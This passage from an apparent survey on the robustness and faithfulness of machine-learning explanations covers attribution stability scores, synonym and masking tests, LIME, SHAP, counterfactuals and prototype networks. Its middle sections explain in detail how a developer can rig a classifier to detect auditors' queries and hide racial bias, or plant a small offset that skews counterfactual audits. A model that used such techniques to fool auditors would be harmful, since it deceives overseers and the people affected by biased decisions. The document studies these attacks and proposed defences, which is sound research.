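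Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* that distances such as Euclidean distance do not match human perception, so they measure the stability of the top-k features instead. Top-k overlap can also fail to match perception, as the shifted pair shows.

### Allowing for small shifts

Researchers have long cited the effect of random noise as evidence that explanations are fragile. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that adding noise to pictures of handwritten digits barely changed the classifier's confidence but changed the explanations considerably. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that much of this fragility comes from the scores used to compare explanations. They reran the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues and found that, under the usual scores, random noise can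 look as strong as a designed attack. In three of their flower photographs, top-k overlap after an attack was between 0.04 and 0.45, even though the highlighted pixels stayed within the flower.

Their remedy is to count a pixel as a match if it lies close to an important pixel in the other heatmap. Let *S* and *T* be the two sets of top-k pixels, and let *N_w(S)* be every pixel within *w* steps of a pixel in *S*, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The ordinary overlap |*S* ∩ *T*|/*k* then becomes

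$$\frac{|N_w(S)\cap T|}{k}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}.$$

With *w* = 1, both versions give the shifted pair a perfect score of 1.

Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues blur each heatmap by averaging every pixel with its neighbours. They prove that blurring never increases the Euclidean distance between two heatmaps, so existing limits on how far a gradient can move still hold. Blurring helps less with the order of the pixels. On the shifted pair, it reduces the Euclidean distance from 19.7 to 5.4 but raises Spearman's correlation only from −0.87 to −0.09.

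On small images of handwritten digits and clothes, ordinary overlap after an attack was near 40%, and a tolerance of one pixel raised it above 90%. Part of this increase would occur for any two heatmaps, because the images have only 784 pixels and the experiment used the top 100. Two heatmaps with their top 100 pixels placed at random would have an expected overlap of 13% without the tolerance and about 69% with it. Ordinary overlap of 40% is therefore 31% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and 90% with the tolerance is 68% of the way. The attack does seem weaker than ordinary overlap suggests, but the rise from 40% to 90% exaggerates how much weaker.

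Kamath and colleagues also propose spreading out the top pixels, because an attack is easier when they are all in one part of an object. Their procedure picks the most important pixel, rules out its neighbours, then repeats this with the remaining pixels. The next table shows how random noise affected ResNet-50 heatmaps of ImageNet photographs.

| Training | Heatmap method | Top-k overlap | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, spread out |
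|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradient | 38% | 79% | 83% |
| Ordinary | DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| Ordinary | Integrated gradients | 26% | 71% | 84% |
| Adversarial | Gradient | 17% | 72% | 80% |
| Adversarial | DeepLIFT | 56% | 97% | 90% |
| Adversarial | Integrated gradients | 19% | 73% | 86% |

For integrated gradients, adversarial training makes heatmaps less stable according to ordinary overlap but slightly more stable according to the other two scores.

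Chance agreement matters even more with a tolerance of three pixels. If two heatmaps of 224 by 224 pixels each had 1,000 top pixels in random places, about 62% would match within three pixels, compared with 2% for exact overlap. Chance agreement can be even higher when the top pixels are spread out, because the 49-pixel windows around 1,000 of them could cover almost all of the image's 50,176 pixels. Top pixels in real heatmaps tend to cluster, so chance agreement is usually lower than these figures, but a score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heatmaps would score.

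Kamath and colleagues also tried an attack that targeted the tolerant score, but it did worse than the original attack under both scores. They conclude that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. Because the new attack did worse even on the score it targeted, its failure is weak evidence that the heatmaps are safe.

They also asked people to compare heatmaps from before and after a perturbation, and reported that 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant score and 30% with top-k overlap. But they counted an answer as agreeing with the tolerant score even if the person found the two heatmaps dissimilar, as long as both seemed related to the image. So the survey does not show that people judge closeness the way the tolerant score does.

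### Synonyms in explanations of text

An explanation of a text classifier is often a list of words in order of importance. An attack replaces words in the text with synonyms until the list changes but the classification doesn't. Each replacement can count as a complete change to the explanation, even if the new word means nearly the same thing. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, measured how much this inflates the success of attacks.

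In one example, a patient describes a rash and feeling sick. The attack replaces "worried" with "alarmed", "really" with "real" and "sick" with "sickly". Four of the seven words in the explanation stay the same. The Jaccard index divides the number of words the two explanations share by the number of distinct words across both, which gives 4/10 = 0.40. Burger gives each replacement partial credit based on how similar the two words are in meaning, which he estimates from word vectors. This raises the index to 0.64, so each replacement counts as about 0.8 of a match.

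He applied the same correction to earlier attacks on two datasets, one of tweets and one of symptom descriptions. An attack succeeded if it brought the similarity below a threshold of 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. The table shows the success rates averaged over these thresholds. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) combines the overlap of the top word, the top two, the top three and so on, and a lower *p* gives more weight to the top of the list.

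| Score | Tweets, unweighted | Tweets, weighted | Symptoms, unweighted | Symptoms, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 54% | 1% | 64% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 59% | 3% | 67% | 2% |
| Kendall (Burger's version) | 98% | 88% | 100% | 96% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 30% | 27% | 18% | 17% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 9% | 0% | 9% | 3% |

The drop for the Jaccard index looks very large because an attack's success depends on a cut-off. For tweets at the 50% threshold, the average similarity after a successful attack was 0.46, so a moderate increase to 0.61 was enough to make an attack fail.

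Burger also did not rerun the attacks with the weighted scores, which would have taken more than a month of extra computing. He considers his conclusions understated because weighting can only raise the similarity. But an attacker who knew about the weighting could look for replacements that change the order of the list, so the near-zero success rates may be too low.

The effect of the correction also depends on how one measures the similarity between words. Burger's word vectors reduced the average success rate for tweets under the Jaccard index to 1%, but a thesaurus, which treats two words as either synonyms or unrelated, reduced it only to 34%.

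Weighting hardly affects Burger's version of Kendall's score. He describes the score as a count of word pairs that the two lists put in opposite orders, but his formula counts the positions where the lists have different words. Moving the last word to the top shifts every other word down one place, so every position differs and the similarity falls to zero. This drop is an instance of the shifted-pixel problem and has little to do with synonyms.

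Some attacks do change what a reader would take from the explanation. In another of Burger's examples, "heartburn" is the most important word before the attack, but its replacement, "indigestion", ranks fifth afterwards, and "choking" ranks first. It therefore seems right that weighting raises RBO with *p* = 0.5 only from 0.16 to 0.17.

### Measuring faithfulness by masking words

Two similar explanations can both be wrong, so researchers also try to measure faithfulness directly. For text, a common method is to mask words, starting with the one that the explanation ranks as most important, until the model changes its prediction. If the explanation is right about which words matter, this should not take long. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, tested a score of this kind,

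$$\text{Fidelity}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{words masked in text }k}{\text{words in text }k},$$

where *K* is the number of texts. A text whose prediction never changes counts as fully masked and contributes nothing to the score.

Some researchers use such scores to decide which of two models is easier to interpret. Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with similar architectures, and explained both with integrated gradients. On a dataset of toxic comments from Wikipedia, the models' classification scores were almost the same (90.3 and 90.7 out of 100), but fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa.

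Most of the difference comes from texts where masking never changed the prediction, which were 9% of the texts for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa. These figures imply that in the remaining texts, BERT changed its prediction after about 67% of the words were masked, and RoBERTa after only about 16%. So RoBERTa did much better on the texts where the method worked as intended, although its overall score was much worse.

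About 91% of the comments in one toxicity dataset are not toxic. Removing words from a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic, so a good classifier should not change its prediction. Crothers and colleagues point out that a low fidelity score can therefore be a sign of robustness. In one news article, an adversarial attack that replaced "vote" with "election" made BERT change the category from world news to business. Masking "vote" caused the same change, but this raised the model's fidelity score.

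Masked texts are also very different from anything the models saw in training. In an excerpt from a positive film review, masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the model's confidence that the review was positive from 99% to 72%. Masking more of the text raised the confidence again, to 95% when only the word "words" was left. Crothers and colleagues compared the models' representations of masked and ordinary texts and found that masking only two words of a short review could move its representation far from the training data. A model's response to such input is hard to predict and may have little to do with how it classifies normal text.

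Training on attacked texts also changed fidelity erratically. BERT's fidelity score on ordinary comments from another dataset rose from 10.3% to 80.5% after training against one attack, but only to 32.1% after training against another. Crothers and colleagues conclude that the score measures sensitivity to masking, and that researchers can use it to compare explanations of the same model but not different models.

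Unrealistic inputs are also a problem for stability scores. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) argue that explanations should be more stable under realistic perturbations than under random ones, which can produce unrealistic data. A low stability score may only mean that the test used inputs outside the range the model can handle.

### Why stability is not enough

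*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh et al.) shows that if the only goal is to keep the explanation from changing, the best choice is a constant explanation, which contains no information about the model.

A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly even if the model's output stays the same. Suppose a bank gets ratings of each applicant from two agencies and uses the higher one, so that *f*(*a*, *b*) = max(*a*, *b*). One applicant has ratings of 5.0 and 4.9, and another has 4.9 and 5.0. Both get a score of 5.0, but the first applicant's score comes from the first agency and the second applicant's comes from the second. The gradient correctly changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A constant explanation of (0.5, 0.5) would wrongly imply that the agencies mattered equally for both applicants.

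Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness by checking whether the attributions predict how the output responds to changes in the input. If Φ(*x*) is the explanation and *I* is a random change, the infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

For the first applicant, suppose *I* lowers either the first or the second rating by 0.1, with equal probability. The gradient predicts both outcomes exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The constant explanation predicts a drop of 0.05 either way, but the actual drop is 0.1 for the first rating and 0 for the second, so its infidelity is 0.0025.

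Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, examine when explanations can be both robust and faithful. They prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model already gives robust explanations. For other models, averaging the model's output over nearby inputs makes explanations more robust, but it can also make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods.

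In the bank example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both ratings and averaging the gradients gives about (0.53, 0.47) for the first applicant and (0.47, 0.53) for the second. The distance between the two explanations falls from 1.41 to 0.08, but neither applicant could tell from these numbers that the bank used only one of her ratings.

Making an explanation more stable doesn't always make it less faithful. A longer version of Yeh and colleagues' *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) considers the worst infidelity within a small neighbourhood of the input. If the explanation changes much more than the model does, this infidelity cannot fall below a certain level, so reducing the excess change may improve both stability and faithfulness. This is compatible with Tan and Tian's result, because smoothing can remove changes in the explanation that don't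 reflect changes in the model's behaviour, but too much smoothing also removes changes that do.

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) complains that existing methods make this trade-off implicitly, so users cannot control it.

Whether a model counts as robust also depends on the explanation method. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), gradient explanations are stable if the model's gradient changes slowly, while explanations made by removing an input and recording the effect only require the model's output to change slowly. The bank's formula meets the second condition but not the first. Setting each rating to zero in turn gives attributions of (0.1, 0) for the first applicant and (0, 0.1) for the second, which are only 0.14 apart. But scaling both to length 1, as *FRInGe* does, raises the distance to 1.41, the same as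 for the gradient.

The size of the perturbations also matters. *FRInGe* tests stability with ten random perturbations of at most 0.02 per value. For either applicant, changes this small could never make the lower rating exceed the higher one, so the gradient would appear perfectly stable in this test.

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations should only have to agree on inputs that the model treats alike. In one test, random noise of up to 0.05 per value made the network misclassify about half of the images, so many of the explanations were for different predictions. Instead of adding noise, the researchers train a separate generator for each image to produce similar images with the same predicted class and a similar score for that class. They measure stability as the average distance between the explanations of these images. This measure ranked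 explanation methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks, whereas the ranking changed under an older measure.

However, Kiourti and colleagues allowed the class score to differ by as much as 5. If the other scores stay the same, a difference of 5 changes the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 148. Even identical scores would not guarantee that the explanations should match, because the two loan applicants get the same score for different reasons. The measure would count the gradient's correct change between the applicants as instability.

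They also report that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, and they ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. They measure fidelity by replacing random sets of pixels with a fixed value; for the handwritten digits, they replace half of the pixels. Like masked texts, the resulting images are unlike the training data, so SmoothGrad's low score may partly reflect how the networks respond to unfamiliar images.

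## Explanations built from nearby points: LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

Several popular methods run a model on many altered copies of an input and build an explanation from the outputs. The same procedure can also test an existing explanation. These methods don't need access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor can use them.

### How LIME and SHAP work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME fits a simple surrogate to the model's behaviour around one input:

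1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. For a table of numbers, add random noise to each value instead.
3. Run the model on every copy, and give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the model's outputs from only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

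If *f* is the model, *g* the surrogate and *z* an altered copy of *x*, the surrogate has to keep this sum small:

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

*D* is a distance, such as cosine distance for text or ℓ₂ distance for images, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and a copy at 2σ has a weight of 0.02. A small sum is evidence that the model relies on the parts with large coefficients, at least near *x*.

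LIME can expose a bad model when nobody has tried to hide its flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. One of the classifier's most important words was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

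The LIME paper also describes cases that LIME cannot handle. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches will explain why, and if the model is far from linear even close to the input *x*, no linear surrogate will be faithful. The paper suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the model on the altered copies of *x* and showing users the result.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also fits a linear surrogate to altered copies. It makes them by keeping some of the input's features and replacing the others with values from a background, a set of reference records. The weight of a copy depends on how many features it keeps. With *M* features, a copy that keeps *k* of them has the weight

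$$\pi(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. These weights come from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players. They guarantee, among other things, that the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for the background.

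SHAP's attributions depend heavily on the background values. For example, an applicant with credit ratings of 5.0 and 4.9 might apply to the bank that uses the higher of two ratings. SHAP averages the effect of each rating over the two orders in which the real ratings can replace the background ones. If both background ratings are 4, inserting 5.0 first adds 1 to the score and 4.9 then adds nothing, while inserting 4.9 first adds 0.9 and 5.0 then adds 0.1. The attributions are therefore 0.55 and 0.45, although her score came from the first agency alone. If both background ratings are 4.95, the attributions are 0.05 and 0. Both pairs are correct Shapley values, but someone who saw only the first pair would think that the agencies mattered almost equally.

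### A biased model that detects the queries

Like masked texts, the altered copies are often unlike anything in the training data. Adding noise to a criminal record, for instance, can produce a defendant with 2.3 previous convictions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They combined a biased classifier *f*, a harmless classifier ψ and a detector of artificial records into a single model:

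$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Real people get the biased decision, while queries from LIME and SHAP mostly get the harmless one. Slack and colleagues built the detector by training a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to tell real records from altered copies.

In this attack, the developer rigs the model but does not alter real inputs, such as a defendant's record. The only artificial inputs are the ones the explanation method generates.

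Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets. COMPAS contains criminal histories and risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Communities and Crime describes American communities, and German Credit describes loan applicants. In each case, the biased classifier used only one sensitive attribute. For COMPAS, it predicted 1 for every African-American defendant and 0 for everyone else. The harmless classifier used a decoy feature. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoy was an invented feature unrelated to race, and for German Credit it was the size of the loan payments relative to income.

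The table shows how often the explanation failed to rank the sensitive attribute first on test records. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased classifier.

| Dataset | Records | Hidden rule | LIME missed it | SHAP missed it | Agreement with hidden rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
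| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

When LIME explained the biased classifier's prediction for one COMPAS defendant, it gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature a coefficient of zero. For the rigged model, it gave race a coefficient of zero and the decoy feature 0.42.

The LIME result is clear because the models built to fool LIME matched the hidden rule on every test record. The SHAP result is weaker than it looks because, in Communities and Crime, the rigged model departed from the hidden rule on 25% of the real test records. This can only happen when the detector misclassifies a real record as artificial and the model uses the harmless classifier's output. For those communities, an explanation based on the decoy is correct. The share of real records misclassified this way is probably higher than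 25%, because the two classifiers will sometimes agree by chance.

SHAP was also harder to fool with a decoy made of two features. Slack and colleagues had the harmless classifier predict 1 if exactly one of two invented features was 1. This moved race out of first place in SHAP's ranking in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. They explain this by the requirement that SHAP's attributions add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features when no single one is most informative.

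Showing users how well the surrogate fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, would not expose the trick. The fit is measured on the altered copies, where the rigged model follows the decoy, so a surrogate that uses only the decoy can fit almost perfectly.

Giving nearby copies more weight does not help either. The attack on COMPAS worked equally well when Slack and colleagues varied LIME's σ between 0.15√*M* and 0.95√*M*, where *M* is the number of features. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature puts a typical copy at a distance of about √*M*, so most copies are not very near. A smaller σ favours the nearest copies, but the detector can still recognise them as artificial.

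Bordt and colleagues advise testing decisions directly, which would work here because counting decisions by race on real COMPAS records would reveal the hidden rule. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, also expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions. Some doubts about LIME and SHAP would remain even if the model were not built to mislead, because there are also impossibility results for attribution.

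### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

The attack depends on the detector's accuracy, which Slack and colleagues measured with the F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that is lowered by both false alarms and misses. LIME's explanations continued to show the use of race until the score reached about 0.8, then abruptly stopped showing it. SHAP's explanations began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector could keep race out of them completely.

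Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value to try to combine the strengths of both methods. They repeated the COMPAS experiment and report that the accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell more gradually than LIME's.

However, they tested the product only against detectors built to fool LIME or SHAP separately. They had planned to build one aimed at the combination but found it too complex, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also did not test whether the product explains honest models well.

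Chauhan and colleagues treat SHAP values as scaling factors between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and some must be whenever a prediction is below the background average. Two negative values have a positive product, so the result does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. The product is also zero if either method gives race a value of zero, so an attacker may only need to fool one method completely.

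### The closest input with another outcome

A counterfactual explanation gives an altered input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter and colleagues use the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Many altered inputs would change the decision, and they consider the one closest to the original input ideal.

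To find it, they start from an input *x* and a desired output *y′* and solve

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term pulls the output towards *y′* and the second keeps *x′* close to *x*. In practice, the search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

For the distance *d*, they suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data, and then adding up the results. Because this distance adds up absolute changes rather than squares, it tends to favour changing only a few features.

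Wachter and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the distance measure with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under plain squared distance, the closest way for her to reach an average prediction was a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an exam score of 20.6. After they adjusted the distance for how much each feature varies, the answer became a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. Changing only the distance shifted the advice from mostly raising her grades to mostly raising her exam score.

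For black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which shows that the predictions depended on race. Race may still have mattered when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual describes only one way to change the outcome.

### The same problem as an adversarial example

An attacker who wants the smallest change that makes a classifier output *y′* solves

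$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'\neq f(x).$$

This is the same problem as finding a counterfactual, because raising λ increases the penalty for missing the target until it acts as a strict condition. Wachter and colleagues also wrote that an adversarial example is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name".

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the solutions coincide. Suppose that the score is linear near the input, *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*, and that the decision changes at a score of zero. DeepFool, a well-known attack, then changes the input by

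$$-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w.$$

If *d* is squared ℓ₂ distance, the method of Wachter and colleagues approaches this same change as the weight on reaching the target grows. With *w* = (3, 4) and a score of −10, that change raises the two features by 1.2 and 1.6. If *d* adds up absolute changes instead, the smallest change raises only the second feature, by 2.5. The result therefore depends on the distance, but an attacker can choose that distance too.

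### What separates an explanation from an attack

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives two examples that can be used to test the proposed distinctions. In the first, a woman applies for a loan on a form that asks for her salary, her open loans and the number of her pets, among other things. She would have got the loan if she had earned €5,000 more and had one fewer open loan, but also if she had claimed two more pets than she has. In the second, a postal service uses a network to read handwritten digits, and somebody adds dots around a 0 so that the network reads it as a 5. Freiesleben counts the extra pets and the dots as adversarial examples, and the change in salary and loans as a counterfactual explanation.

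Wachter and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples are unrealistic and use unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many variables. The claim about distances fails in the pets example, where the woman changes a single entry. It also fails for some images. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) cites attacks that make a network misclassify a picture by changing one pixel.

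Realism doesn't distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples either, because adversarial changes can be realistic. An applicant could easily have two more pets, and envelopes get dirty. Browne and Swift add that networks still misclassify some adversarial images after they are printed and photographed. Attackers can also restrict their search to realistic data. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both search for realistic inputs with a generative model, and proved that their objectives are identical if they use the same generative model and may change every feature.

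Browne and Swift attribute the difference to whether the features mean anything to people. They argue that the same computation explains a loan decision but not an image label because an applicant understands income, while the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. This fits the dots example reasonably well, but not the pets example, since anyone can understand "you would have got the loan with two more pets". Freiesleben objects that researchers have built attacks on tabular data with meaningful features, and have also produced image counterfactuals that people seem to understand.

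He argues instead that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be. A classifier that is never wrong would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks similar to a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples. A 0 with dots around it is still a 0, so if the dots change the classifier's label, the image is an adversarial example. If someone instead adds a stroke that turns a 5 into a real 6, the new label is correct and the change is only a counterfactual.

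The criterion is harder to apply to the loan. Pets have no obvious bearing on whether the woman will repay, so approving her with two more pets would be a mistake if the bank was right to refuse her, and correct if it was wrong. The bank can't tell which, because it never learns whether people it refused would have repaid. Browne and Swift go further and say that a loan decision has no independent truth to compare it with. Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example covers only inputs that have a true label, so it may not apply to loans at all.

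An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model behaves, whether or not the model classifies the input correctly. The bank's model would have approved the woman if she had two more pets, and she learns more about the model from that fact than she would from a sensible remark about her salary. An adversarial example can therefore be a faithful explanation of a bad model, even if it is useless as advice.

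### When the search misses the closest point

Freiesleben also holds that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an attack only has to be close enough. If the explanation given to an applicant includes an unnecessary change, such as from female to male, she will think that her gender mattered even if the model ignores it. But the usual methods are not guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual. They start at or near the original input and improve it in small steps, so they can stop at a point that no small step improves, even when a closer counterfactual exists elsewhere.

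In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks so that the local minimum a counterfactual search reaches depends on where the search starts. A search from a real record ends far from it, but if the model's owner first adds a small fixed change δ to the record, the search ends much closer. In one example, δ changed a man's age by half a year. The owner can add δ for members of a favoured group and leave it out when an auditor is checking whether the groups are treated alike. This attack therefore combines a rigged model with an altered input.

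Slack and colleagues train the network in two stages. They first choose δ and the network together, so that the network is accurate, δ is small and adding δ changes the outcome. They then keep δ fixed and adjust the network so that the average distance to a counterfactual is similar for both groups when δ is not added, but much smaller for the favoured group when it is.

They tested four search methods on the Communities and Crime dataset, where the favourable outcome was a prediction of low violent crime and the protected group was majority-black communities. The table gives the average distance from the original record to the counterfactual, a proxy for the effort a community would need to change its prediction.

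| Search method | Protected group | Other communities | Other communities with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| The same, with a preference for fewer changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Prototypes (favours realistic results) | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE (offers several counterfactuals) | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

For the method of Wachter and colleagues, an auditor would see almost no difference between the groups, yet adding δ cuts the distance by a factor of 20. The manipulation is easier to notice with DiCE, where the protected group already has to go 16% farther without δ. The manipulated networks had accuracies between 77.9% and 81.1%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. The attack was weaker on German Credit, which has 7 numerical features instead of 99, and δ roughly halved the distance for DiCE.

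The counterfactual found with δ also works for the original record, because the distance of 1.76 is measured from that record. The counterfactual that the ordinary search finds, at a distance of 35.31, does change the outcome, but it is not the closest one, so the explanation overstates how much has to change. Checking whether the counterfactuals look realistic would probably not expose the rigging, since those from the rigged networks were only slightly less realistic than those from an ordinary network.

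Slack and colleagues tried several defences against the attack on Wachter and colleagues' method. When they added random noise to the starting point, the advantage gained by adding δ fell to a factor of 1.2, but the network's accuracy fell to 75.3%. When the search started at a random point, the advantage was a factor of 4.3. Wachter and colleagues had recommended running the search from several random points and keeping the best result, which should be harder to fool than a single random start. Letting the search change fewer features also weakened the attack, with little effect on accuracy. Using a network with a quarter of the parameters weakened it too, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%.

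The attack also requires the owner to know which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because public agencies often publish their tests, but they leave open whether a network rigged against one method would fool another. They call for counterfactual methods with optimality guarantees. With such a guarantee, the auditor would know that no input closer than the one found changes the outcome, even if the search began from a misleading starting point.

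## Explaining a prediction by its closest stored examples

Prototype networks explain a prediction by comparison, much as birdwatchers often justify an identification by matching a bird's head and wing to those in a field guide. The networks store examples during training and classify a new input by its distance from each one. The nearest examples serve as the explanation. This comparison is part of the computation that produces the prediction, whereas LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches examine a trained model from outside.

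### How a prototype network classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the design that most later work builds on. They trained it on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, each with at least 128 numbers. ProtoPNet then compares every vector *z* in the grid with 2,000 stored vectors, the prototypes, of which each species has ten. The similarity score for a prototype *p* is

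$$s(p)=\max_{z}\;\ln\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\varepsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. Because of the maximum, only the best-matching place in the photograph counts. To get the total for a species, the network multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights start at 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and the last stage of training pushes the negative ones towards zero.

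Suppose that ε is 0.0001, the weights are 1 and 0, and each species has only a head and a wing prototype. If the squared distances to the woodpecker's prototypes are 0.01 and 0.1, the scores are 4.61 and 2.40, which total 7.00. If the squared distances to the sparrow's prototypes are 1 and 4, the scores are 0.69 and 0.22, which total 0.92. The network therefore gives odds of about 440 to 1 for the woodpecker over the sparrow. The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero, so one nearly exact match can outweigh several moderate ones. For example, reducing the first squared distance from 0.01 to 0 would double its score to 9.21.

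A prototype is a vector, so to give users a picture of it, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype during training with the nearest vector from a training photograph of the same species. They show users the part of that photograph that matches the prototype most strongly. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the corresponding ordinary network.

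### What the distance settles

The explanation "This is a woodpecker because its head looks like that head" contains two claims. The first is that the small distance between the two heads raised the woodpecker's score, which is true by construction, so the explanation is faithful in that sense. The second is that a person would see the heads as similar. Chen and colleagues infer this from the small distance, but that distance is between two vectors inside an ordinary network, and the formula does not tie those vectors to what people see.

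Their evidence for the resemblance is a set of examples in which the patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same part of a bird, such as the head of a black-footed albatross. This is reasonable evidence for ordinary photographs. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that the explanations need something stronger: the network must treat two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person.

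Shortening the explanation also weakens the first claim. Users see a handful of prototypes, but the prediction depends on 2,000 scores, each the best of 49 comparisons. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) looks for sets of such components sufficient to guarantee the prediction. A single image can require thousands of components, and the paper concludes that the usual short explanations can be misleading. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to prototype networks that use other distances.

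### One image with another's representation

Evidence against the second claim is older than ProtoPNet. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image *x_s* and an unrelated guide image *x_g*, and searched for a slightly altered source whose representation φ matched the guide's:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert \phi(x')-\phi(x_g)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x_s\rVert_\infty<\delta .$$

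They usually set δ to 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, which left hardly any visible trace. This attack has to move an image to a particular point, whereas an ordinary attack only has to push it into the region of a wrong class, which may be very large.

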